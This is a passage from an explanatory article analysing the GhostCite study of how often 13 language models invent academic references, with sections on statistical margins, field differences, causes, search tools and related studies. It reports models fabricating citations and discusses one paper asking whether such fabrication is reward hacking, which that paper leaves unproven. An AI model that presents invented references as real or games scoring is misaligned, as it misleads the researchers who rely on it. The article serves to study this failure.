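| Grok 4 | 99.03% | 28,627 | 79.98% | ±1.88 | 19.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.35% | 27,164 | 87.47% | ±1.60 | 11.8% |
| Hunyuan | 62.90% | 16,094 | 94.93% | ±1.29 | 2.8% |

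The overall fabrication rate of 50.29% is mostly a result of which 13 models the team chose, and it is a poor guide to any particular model. GPT-5's rate is close to it, but most of the others differ from it by more than 15 percentage points. The overall rate also depends on how many readable references each model produced. Hunyuan and UI-TARS (the ByteDance model labeled Seed) had high fabrication rates but relatively few readable references, so they raise the overall rate less than they would have with complete answers. Giving every model equal weight raises it to 53.2%, and leaving out the four small models lowers it to about 40%.

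### How unreadable answers change the ranking

Formatting problems eliminated 61% of the 28,800 references requested from UI-TARS, 44% of Hunyuan's and 13% of Kimi's, but none of Claude's. The fabrication rates are correct for the readable answers, but they are no longer a comparison of the models on the same set of requests.

Dividing the valid references by the number requested changes the models' ranking. Claude passes GLM-4.5, and Llama 4 passes Kimi. UI-TARS falls from tenth place to twelfth, below Grok 4 and Phi-4, because it produced about 2,400 valid references while Grok 4 produced about 5,700.

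The better denominator depends on who will use the answer. A program that expects JSON can't use a broken file, so the last column of the table is a good guide to how much usable material it would get. A person can often read a list with a missing bracket, so for them the column understates the usable output of Kimi, Hunyuan and UI-TARS. The fabrication rate is closer to what that person would find, provided the answers that couldn't be parsed were about as accurate as the rest.

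Nobody has checked the references missing from Hunyuan's total. Its fabrication rate would be 53% if all of them were real and 97% if all were fabricated. The true rate is probably much nearer 97%, since there is no obvious reason why a model would cite real papers more often in answers with broken formatting. Claude's rate does not have this uncertainty.

Dividing the number of fabricated references by the number requested would be a poor alternative. UI-TARS produced about 8,700 fabricated references that the team could read, and Kimi produced about 10,400. By that measure, UI-TARS would rank fifth of the 13 models, ahead of Kimi, only because more than half of its answers were unusable.

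### Where the margins come from

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved a result. For a proportion, the usual formula for the margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of independent observations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers report such margins with the results of language model tests, which they often omit.

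The formula gives a margin of ±0.41 points for DeepSeek if *n* is its 27,973 readable references. The published margin is ±1.65, four times as wide, which corresponds to an *n* of about 1,720. DeepSeek gave readable answers to 97.67% of its 1,760 requests, or 1,719. The same calculation reproduces the margins of the other 12 models. Xu and colleagues evidently treated each answer as one observation, however many references it contained.

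That was much better than counting every reference separately, because the references in one answer are not independent. The model produces them all in response to the same example paper, and writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Most of the list may be real if the topic is familiar to the model, but several invented references are likely to appear together if it isn't. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage. In one such test, DROP, accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the estimated uncertainty.

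Survey statisticians use a formula by Leslie Kish to work out how much information such grouped observations contain. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives it as

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average group size, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

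DeepSeek's readable answers contained 16.3 references on average. If *ρ* were 1, every answer would be entirely real or entirely fabricated, the design effect would be 16.3, and the 27,973 references would carry as much information as 1,719 independent ones. The published margins correspond to this case, the most extreme grouping possible within an answer. Models mix real and invented references in the same list, so *ρ* is lower than 1 and the margins more than account for the dependence between references in the same answer.

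### Repeated requests in the same 40 fields

The margins don't account for dependence between answers, even though the team sent each model the same 240 combinations of field, list length and setting several times. All 44 requests in a field were also about the same subject, and probably the same example paper.

Miller advises against counting repeated answers to one question as if they came from different questions. Repeats reduce the uncertainty about how a model responds to that question, but not about how it would respond to others. In one of Miller's worked examples, asking every question six times instead of once reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by five-ninths. Even an unlimited number of repeats would reduce it by only two-thirds. The remaining third depends on which questions the test contains, and can be reduced only by adding more questions.

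Whether this makes the GhostCite margins too narrow depends on what a reader wants to learn from them. In February 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which distinguishes two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST, the two require different methods for estimating uncertainty.

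If the team sent DeepSeek the same 240 combinations again, the new rate would probably fall well within 1.65 points of the old one. But most readers want to know how the model would do with other topics and example papers. For estimating that, the study has closer to 40 independent observations per model than 1,720.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose GPT-5's fabrication rates vary across the 40 fields as much as the rates averaged over the models, which have a standard deviation of about 13 points. References in the same field would then be only slightly correlated, with a *ρ* of about 0.07. But GPT-5 gave about 709 readable references per field, and with groups that large, even this slight correlation produces a design effect of about 51. Its 28,366 references would carry only as much information as about 560 independent ones, and the margin would grow from ±2.36 to about ±4 points.

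The true margin for a single model could well be wider, because averaging over 13 models hides some of the variation between fields. The correction is also less reliable with only 40 fields. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and notes that the standard method tends to underestimate uncertainty below that. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, far more than the 40 fields here.

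Margins of this kind don't cover measurement errors such as false flags, which may have raised DeepSeek's rate by about as much as its published margin.

### Which differences are safe to report

Comparing two models requires the margin for the difference between their rates, which is larger than the margin for either one. If the two results are independent, it is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For GLM-4.5 and Claude, that is √(1.94² + 1.93²), or ±2.7 points. Their rates are 0.59 points apart, so the study does not show that GLM-4.5 fabricates citations less often than Claude.

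The next table applies this to several neighboring models. If each model's own margin were ±4 points, as in the calculation for GPT-5, the margin for each difference would be about ±6 points.

| Models compared | Difference (points) | Margin from the published figures | Safe to report as a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GLM-4.5 | 7.02 | ±2.5 | Probably |
| GLM-4.5 and Claude 4 | 0.59 | ±2.7 | No |
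| Qwen-3 and Kimi | 18.34 | ±3.1 | Yes |
| Kimi and Llama 4 | 3.98 | ±3.4 | No |
| Llama 4 and GPT-5 | 5.08 | ±3.3 | No |
| Gemini and ERNIE | 12.43 | ±3.2 | Yes |
| Seed and Grok 4 | 1.34 | ±3.3 | No |

Kimi's lead over Llama 4 exceeds the published margins of error but falls within the wider ones, and it reverses when the denominator is the number of references requested. GPT-5's position is also unstable, because the 50.92% in the table averages two quite different results. With the search and reasoning options off, its rate was 42.54%, about the same as Kimi's and slightly lower than Llama 4's. With them on, it rose to 58.97%, about the same as Gemini's.

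The large gaps between models are much more reliable than the small ones. DeepSeek, GLM-4.5, Claude and Qwen-3 have rates below 24%. Kimi, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Gemini fall between 41% and 60%, and the other five exceed 71%. No plausible margin of error would move a model from one of these groups to another. Within the groups, exact ranks mean little, although DeepSeek probably did better than the other three in its group.

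The models can be compared more precisely because they all received the same requests. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the uncertainty of those differences. If two models have high rates in the same fields, the subtraction cancels out much of the variation between fields. With a correlation of 0.5 between their rates, a margin of ±6 points would shrink to about ±4. Xu and colleagues chart each model's rate in each field, so readers could make this comparison field by field.

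Searching the table for differences can also turn up some that are due to chance. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so at the usual 5% significance level, about four pairs would appear to differ even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for comparing language models, applies a stricter test across all the pairs, including unreported ones. The gaps between the three groups would easily remain significant after such a correction, but Kimi's lead over Llama 4 would not.

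### The chance that a whole list is real

At a fabrication rate of 14%, a single reference is probably real, but the risk of at least one fabrication rises quickly as a list gets longer. If a model fabricated each reference independently with probability *p*, the chance that a list of *k* references contained no fabrications would be (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Here, a reference counts as real if its title exists, even if its other details are wrong. At DeepSeek's rate, two references would both be real about 74% of the time, and ten would all be real about 22% of the time. At Claude's rate, the figures are 61% and 9%. GPT-5 would produce ten real references about once in 1,200 attempts.

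DeepSeek and Claude fabricated citations at slightly higher rates in lists of ten (15.31% and 23.00%, respectively) than in longer lists. At those rates, the chance that a list of ten contains no fabrications falls to 19% for DeepSeek and 7% for Claude.

These calculations assume that fabrications are spread evenly, but they cluster in subjects that the model has learned little about. DeepSeek's rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in arXiv's catch-all class, Other Computer Science. At those rates, about 77% of ten-reference lists on computer vision would contain no fabrications, compared with about one in 1,700 in the catch-all class. If half the lists came from each field, 38% of them would contain no fabrications, whereas applying the average rate of 27.55% to every list would give only 4%.

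Clustering therefore makes lists without fabrications more common than the simple calculation suggests. The number of fabrications stays the same, about 1.4 per ten references at DeepSeek's overall rate, but they fall in fewer lists. If every list were entirely real or entirely fabricated, 86% of DeepSeek's lists would be entirely real. The actual share should lie between 22% and 86%. The team asked each model for ten references 960 times, and someone could find the actual share by counting the saved, readable answers in which every reference was valid.

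The overall rate of 22% is a poor guide to any single list of references. A list on a famous topic is likely to have a lower rate of invented citations, and a list on an obscure topic can have a far higher one. If one reference is fabricated, others in the list are more likely to be fabricated too, because the model probably recalls few real papers on the topic.

### What "up to 95%" describes

The highest rate in the range, 94.93%, is for *Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct*, one of the four small models. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. The rate is based on 1,107 readable answers to requests about computer science, and the prompt did not allow the model to give fewer references than requested.

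Hunyuan did very badly at listing real papers, but it may still be good at other work. Tencent reports on its page for the model that Hunyuan scored 87.3 on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, while OpenAI's o1 scored 74.3. Solving these problems depends more on reasoning than on remembering exact titles.

"Up to" also refers to the worst result, which depends heavily on which models the team included. Without Hunyuan, the highest rate would be Phi-4's 87%. Without any of the four small models, it would be Grok 4 Fast's 80%, and the median of the remaining nine would be 42%.

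## Which references models recall and which they invent

The fabrication rate depends on the subject as well as the model. Averaged over the 13 models, it was nearly three times as high in Digital Libraries as in Computation and Language. The rate for DeepSeek, the most reliable model overall, ranged from 2.6% in Computer Vision to 52.5% in Other Computer Science.

| Highest average rates | | Lowest average rates | |
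|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Libraries | 80.19% | Computation and Language | 28.80% |
| Other Computer Science | 75.38% | Social and Information Networks | 29.31% |
| Networking and Internet Architecture | 73.42% | Data Structures and Algorithms | 29.76% |
| Emerging Technologies | 69.38% | General Literature | 31.50% |
| Computer Science and Game Theory | 64.04% | Computational Complexity | 32.23% |

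The field names here come from the study's list of arXiv codes, because its table of results by field gives the wrong names for six codes. For example, the table lists the 45.58% rate for Neural and Evolutionary Computing under "Networking".

Some models did far better or worse in one field than they did overall. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 21.84% of its references overall but 97.2% in Digital Libraries, where GPT-5 fabricated 93.0%. In Hardware Architecture, Grok 4 Fast fabricated 99.2% and DeepSeek 8.6%.

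Part of the gap between fields probably comes from the example papers in the prompts. In eight classes, the most frequent real title was a September 2025 paper that had very likely served as the example. The average rate of invented citations in those classes is 60.7%, compared with 48.2% in the other 32. A new, narrow example may have steered the models toward topics they recall little about. But poor recall could also explain why the example was the most frequent real title, since a copied title has less competition when models recall few real papers. Repeating the requests with several example papers per class would distinguish between these explanations.

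### Grok 4's 100% in Artificial Intelligence

None of Grok 4 Fast's references in the Artificial Intelligence class matched a real title. Xu and colleagues found that the model had pieced most of them together from the example papers. Given a hypothetical example paper titled "Memory-Efficient Planning for Language Agents", it might produce "Language Agents with Efficient Planning Memory", which suits the topic but isn't the title of a real work.

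The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many AI papers Grok can recall. The most frequent real title in the class was "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, and it would be surprising if Grok had never learned it. More likely, Grok responded to the request for related references by rearranging the words in the prompt.

Without Grok's result, the average for the class would be about 53% instead of 57.32%. Leaving out the class would lower Grok's overall rate only slightly, from 79.98% to about 79.5%. Grok may have rearranged example titles in other fields too, but the team describes the pattern only in this one.

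### How often the same titles come back

The team also measured how often a model gives the same titles when it receives the same request again. For each model, they pooled the references from all runs with the same field, list length and settings, and calculated

repetition score = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of references)

If 120 references contain 60 different titles, the score is 0.5. Xu and colleagues calculated the score separately for real and fabricated references. The average for real references ranged from 0.19 for Phi-4 to 0.58 for DeepSeek, and the average for fabricated references ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. Every model repeated its real references more than its fabricated ones.

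A model can't reach a score of 1, which Xu and colleagues describe as perfect consistency, without repeating a title within a list. Twelve identical lists of ten titles score 1 − 10/120, or about 0.92, and four identical lists of 30 score only 0.75, so DeepSeek's 0.58 is closer to the maximum than it looks.

Copied example papers also raise the score for real references, especially in models that gave few real ones. This may be why Hunyuan scored 0.35, slightly above Kimi, although only 5% of its references were real.

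The four models with the lowest fabrication rates repeated their fabrications most, with scores between 0.18 and 0.23. No other model exceeded 0.10. Some of the repeated titles may belong to real works that CiteVerifier failed to find, since a larger share of the flags for these models are probably false. Others may be real titles that the model gets wrong the same way each time.

References that models repeat are usually real. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten commercial models in four subject areas. References that a model gave at least twice in repeated runs of a prompt were real 88.9% of the time, and those given by three or more models were real 95.6% of the time. Models that have learned a real title from similar text tend to reproduce it in the same words, whereas an invented title can take many forms.

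### From training text to an invented title

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Each time a reference appears in those documents, training makes its words slightly more likely to follow one another. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists, blog posts and course pages, so once the model has written the first words of the title, it is almost certain to write the rest correctly. A paper that appears only once or twice has little effect on the model, so the model fills the entry with surnames, journals and title words that are common in the field.

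In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) gives an example from marketing. When asked for papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced a reference titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the authors' surnames, the start of the title and the journal came from different real publications. The model made up the numbers and the rest of the title.

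Niimi then asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 were real works with mistakes in the details, and 17 did not exist. Among the real works, the generated record tended to be closer to the true one when the paper had more citations. The correlation between this similarity and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75, and the midpoint of the improvement on a fitted curve was at about 90 citations.

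Niimi also reports that GPT-4.1 recalls papers almost word for word above about 1,250 citations. That number is only the lowest citation count among the near-perfect records, and GPT-4.1 got some papers with far more citations wrong. For example, it added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title of a paper on generative adversarial networks that had 19,612 citations. Niimi attributes this to interference between several famous papers with similar titles and the same lead author. CiteVerifier would have counted this reference as fabricated.

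The correlation covers only real works, because an invented paper has no citation count. It shows that the model reproduces highly cited papers more accurately, but it doesn't directly show that the model invents more references when it knows only obscure papers. Differences between topics provide some evidence for this. In the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, as Naser summarizes it, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

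Naser's own results fit this pattern too. The median citation count of the real references ranged from 359 to 1,133 across models. The two models with the lowest medians, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had fabrication rates of 47.2% and 56.8%, while the two with the highest medians, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, had the lowest fabrication rates.

Models also seem to start their lists with the references they have learned best. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models and found that accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply. For one, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the share of correct titles fell from 55.2% in lists of five to 34.4% in lists of 15. The GhostCite averages hardly changed between lists of 10 and 30, so the effect may be strongest in short lists or in smaller models.

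### Why recent years look worst

Models fabricated 27.61% of the references they dated to 2000. That share rises steadily with the year and reaches 98.75% for 2025. The number of real references is fairly even from 2000 to 2014, increases until 2020 and then declines, while the number of fabricated ones grows roughly exponentially.

The models supplied these years, and an invented paper has no true year to compare them with. Niimi found almost no relation between a paper's citation count and whether GPT-4.1 got its year right, and suggests that the model guesses a year typical of the field. In the four faulty records that Niimi prints next to the correct ones, the model gave the year as 2023, although the papers date from 2020 to 2022. Niimi had asked for recent papers in the prompt and included a sample entry dated 2023, which may have contributed.

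If models tend to put recent dates on invented papers, the fabrication rate will rise with publication year even if recent papers are no harder to recall. A better test is to compare results with and without an explicit request for recent work. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models 144 questions, with and without a required range of publication years. The ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, and the prompts named no example papers. With the date range, the share of references they could match to a real work fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o.

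Some of that drop could come from real older papers with false recent dates. Zhao and colleagues required a score of 0.85 for a match, and a wrong year lowers the score by up to 0.15, so one more mistake would put such a paper below the threshold. But they labeled a reference fabricated only if it scored below 0.60 or the search returned nothing, and a correct title alone is worth 0.60. False dates therefore can't explain why the share of references labeled fabricated also rose, from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet and from 28.1% to 45.1% for GPT-4o.

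Naser made a similar comparison without specifying the years. Requests for "recent and influential" references produced a fabrication rate of 74.1%, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones. All ten models did worse on the recent works, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

A model without working search can't recall a paper published after its training cut-off, the date after which its training data contains nothing new. This accounts for much of the near-total failure for 2025 papers, but not for the rise in failures that begins with papers from the early 2000s. Among papers published before the cut-off, newer ones have had less time to collect citations and therefore appear less often in the training text. That would make them harder to recall, as it does with obscure papers, and produce a gradual rise.

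Slow indexing probably had little effect, though it could make real new papers look fabricated. Most of the real papers that a model can recall predate its cut-off, so the indexes had months or years to add them before the test. CiteVerifier also searched the open web. When Xu and colleagues checked 400 flagged references by hand, only three were real works that the indexes covered poorly. Checking a sample of references dated 2024 and 2025 would test this more directly.

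The example papers probably exaggerated the pattern. A model that has to list work related to a September 2025 paper is likely to put recent dates on the references it invents. Exact copies of the examples have the opposite effect, because CiteVerifier counts them as real, but the models probably gave many of these copies earlier, guessed years. The eight likely examples appeared 1,084 times in total. If every copy had been dated 2025, and only 1.25% of the references with that date were real, the models would have given about 87,000 references dated 2025, more than a quarter of the total.

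Experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Naser show that models invent more references when people ask for recent work. GhostCite's exact percentages for each year are less reliable because they also depend on the dates models guess and on the choice of examples.

### Facts that appear once in training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for why rare facts lead to errors in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further as assistants.

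Kalai and colleagues start from a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is true. A language model can do this if it assigns higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. It will often misjudge statements when no pattern separates the true from the false. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that misjudges statements must also generate false ones, at a rate at least about twice its rate of misjudgments.

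Birthdays are a good example of facts without a pattern, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. When many items in a sample occur only once, the sample probably missed many others. The model cannot work out those missing birthdays from the data it has.

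For facts of this kind, the full result is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training data, and standard training keeps it small. For questions about birthdays, *E* = 364. With 100 million examples, *s* = 20% and *δ* = 0, the minimum error rate is about 18%.

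Much of a reference is arbitrary, like a birthday, because a paper's topic does not determine its authors or page numbers. But the theorem's minimum does not apply to the GhostCite rates, because the theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer besides "I don't know". A request for ten papers on computer vision has thousands of correct answers, and a model could choose only papers it had seen many times. Kalai and colleagues also stress that errors are inevitable only for base models, because a later version could decline to answer when unsure. The theorem helps explain why models can't recall rare references, but not why they offer a false one instead of a famous one or none at all.

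### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the second problem to how developers score their models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

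They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, *p*, is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still has a higher expected score than no answer under the usual scoring.

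Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training encourages invented citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure, for example by supplying references that only look like evidence. Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 open-weight models, covering four stages of training in each of three model families. On questions about obscure real works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for models at the final stage.

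That comparison overstates the change in honesty, because base models seldom cite anything. Only 5.3% of one base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of its final version's. Most of the increase also came in the first stage of training after the base model, when developers train the model to imitate sample answers. Developers reward preferred answers only in later stages, so those rewards can't have caused most of the increase.

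Changing only the prompt had a clearer effect. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in the models that had received further training. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources produced a share of about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Some of the rest arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fabricated one.

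Naboulsi predicted that further training would increase fabrication most for obscure real works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest. Neither the original 12 models nor the expanded set of 15 showed this pattern. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because a model that simply follows the instruction to cite would behave the same way. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

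The models gave 4,950 citations when the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, compared with 9,414 for the plain question. The GhostCite prompt did not allow models to admit uncertainty instead of citing.

### Signs of fabrication inside the model

A model's internal activity might show whether a reference is real or invented, if the model processes the two differently. Researchers look for such differences by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers the model computes while it processes text. They often report the probe's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it rates a random invented reference as more likely to be invented than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

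Naboulsi's probe of an eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.886 on citations from questions held out of training. A probe trained to separate true from false general statements scored 0.434 on the same model's citations, no better than chance. So the first probe's signal is not a general marker of falsehood.

Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for the authors, title, year, journal or conference, and DOI in references from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each probe detected errors in its own field, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92, but did little better than chance on the others. A model can evidently process a correct title and an invented author list in the same entry without a single internal signal that the reference as a whole is bad.

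Neither experiment shows that a model's internal activity marks a reference as false before the model writes it, because the probes used activity from the words of the reference. The probes may partly detect features visible in the text, such as common surnames or generic titles. Naser trained a classifier on the text of references alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.876. The data differ, so this score is not directly comparable with the probes' scores, but a high AUC alone is weak evidence that a model internally distinguishes real references from false ones.

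The results of Chen and colleagues' other experiment are harder to explain by wording. They found a small set of neurons, the model's individual computing units, whose activity was associated with errors in particular fields. Strengthening these neurons produced more errors, and suppressing them produced fewer. Switching off randomly chosen neurons brought no such improvement.

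## Repeating the test with other tasks, working search and newer models

Xu and colleagues ran half of their requests with the online search and reasoning options on and half with them off. Turning them on changed the fabrication rate by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models. Phi-4's, for example, went from 87.47% to 87.48%. ERNIE's fell by 7.65 points to 68.12%, while Llama 4's rose by 3.27 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-5's rose from 42.54% to 58.97%. UI-TARS's rose from 75.78% to 94.50%, but it gave only about 1,700 readable references with the options on.

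The nine tiny changes look like the result of running the same test twice, which fits Xu and colleagues' warning that OpenRouter's switches may not have started the companies' search tools. The team takes the results as a sign that invented references come from a basic limit on what the models know about the literature, rather than from particular ways of prompting them. The comparison can't support that, because a model with working search doesn't have to know a paper in advance.

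The references dated 2025 also suggest that the model wasn't retrieving papers from the web in the search setting. Only 1.25% of these references were real across both settings. If each setting produced half of them, at most 2.5% of those from the search setting were real, and a model retrieving papers should have done far better.

Either search or reasoning could have caused the rise for GPT-5, so the comparison provides very little evidence about whether search helps.

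### Tests in which the models searched

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, connected to each company's own interface because, they explain, services that offer many models through one interface do not support the settings the search tools need. They also logged the searches and found that the models ran one for 97.4% of the requests.

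Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models had to write an entry for each paper in BibTeX, a standard file format for references. The researchers then compared nine fields of each entry with records from publishers and indexes. Fixed rules settled 93.6% of the comparisons, and another language model judged the rest. The three models got 83.6% of the fields right, left out 10.1% and invented 1.8%. Only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field, even with a lenient check of the author field, which needed only the first author's surname to match.

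The 1.8% isn't comparable to GPT-5's 51% in GhostCite, because a model can hardly invent a paper when the request names a real one. The test shows that models with working search still copy records badly. They got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the gap to the models' reliance on memory even when they can search. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, although its knowledge ends in October 2024, before either year. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that drop to slow indexing.

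More searching did not bring more accuracy either. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and got 81.4% of the fields right, while Gemini consulted a median of eight and got 88.9% right.

Writing a literature review is closer to what researchers do, because the model has to find the papers itself. In a 2026 preprint, Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), the researchers found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Pure fabrications made up only 0.6% of the errors, or at most about 15 references. Another 77% were misattributions, in which the PubMed number led to a different article.

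GPT-5.5 with search may have invented anywhere from almost none to 11.5% of its references, so Yesil Science is premature in concluding that the era of completely fabricated references is over. The share is uncertain because an invented title with another article's PubMed number also fits the description of a misattribution. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination in published papers and classes it as suspected fabrication.

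The best direct comparison of models with and without search is in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked a range of models 950 questions on law, research, medicine and coding, followed each with further questions, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside coding, an automated judge looked up the cited sources and read the relevant text to check whether it supported the claims. A claim failed if the reference was bad or the source didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 60% of claims without search and about 30% with it.

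Search halved the errors, but the 30% covers more than fabricated citations. It includes claims that misrepresent a real, correctly cited paper, and Fan and colleagues report that these remain common with search on. It also includes errors on the coding questions, where a typical error is a software package that does not exist. The judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

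### When the model already has real papers to cite

A search tool has to find suitable papers, and the model then has to cite them correctly. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) isolates the citing step by showing models 30 papers in each prompt and letting them cite up to ten. In the first round, at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the papers shown. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.36%. In the test by Naser, the same model fabricated 56.8% of its references, the highest rate of the ten models tested.

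This is strong evidence that models rarely invent references when they have enough real ones in front of them. It fits the results for OpenEvidence, a medical tool that answers questions from published literature. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers confirmed all 47 of its references, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 and ChatGPT-4o five of 33. But with only 47 references, a true fabrication rate of up to about 6% could have produced no fabrications.

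Systems built around a model can also invent many references. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi and colleagues had six medical AI research systems write whole manuscripts, and the share of hallucinated references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8%. That a product is made for research is therefore little evidence that its references are real.

### Changing the task

As in GhostCite, Topaz and colleagues gave the models no working search and judged whether a work exists by its title. Their task was quite different, though. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. They searched four indexes for each title and reviewed every close match by hand, which helps avoid accepting a similar title that belongs to another paper.

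In the biomedical test, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses contained a fabricated reference, and individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. GhostCite's overall rate was 50.29%, with a range from 14% to 95%. The similarity suggests that GhostCite's wide range is not specific to computer science or to long lists of references. However, both studies mixed leading models with very small ones, and in the biomedical test, when a developer had models of several sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Scout identified a real paper with a working identifier in 2.2% of its responses, compared with 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick.

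A single model can still score very differently across tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated 14.2% of its references in GhostCite and 28.9% in Naser's test, which covered structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. In the biomedical test, only 45.4% of its responses gave a real paper with a working identifier. DeepSeek did better than Llama 4 Maverick in all three tests, so their ranking was more consistent than their rates.

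Zhao and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the instructions. Besides the limit on publication years, they tested a request for a survey of several approaches, with eight references instead of five. With the survey request, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that matched a real work rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, while the share for Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. Asking for a longer list evidently does less harm to the accuracy of a model that knows more papers.

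They also told the models not to claim access to their training documents, which had little effect. Combining all three instructions cut the share of matched references to 10.6% for Claude Sonnet and 0.5% for GPT-4o. The limit on years alone had lowered it nearly as much.

Rates are much lower when models cite well-known material. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton University gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. They checked the roughly 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of its citations, or about one in 15.

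The early GPT-4o models were much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 was significantly worse than those GPT-4o models. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Some of the increase in invented citations may therefore come from citing cases that are harder to recall, rather than from a decline in the model's ability to recall any given case.

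ChatGPT-5 did about as well on orthopedic treatment. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five people asked it about 70 recommendations from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 2,736 references they collected, 7.13% were fabricated. GPT-5's rate in GhostCite was seven times as high. The gap may be partly because the chatbot can search the web by itself and because treatment guidelines are usually based on prominent studies.

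### Letting a model decline

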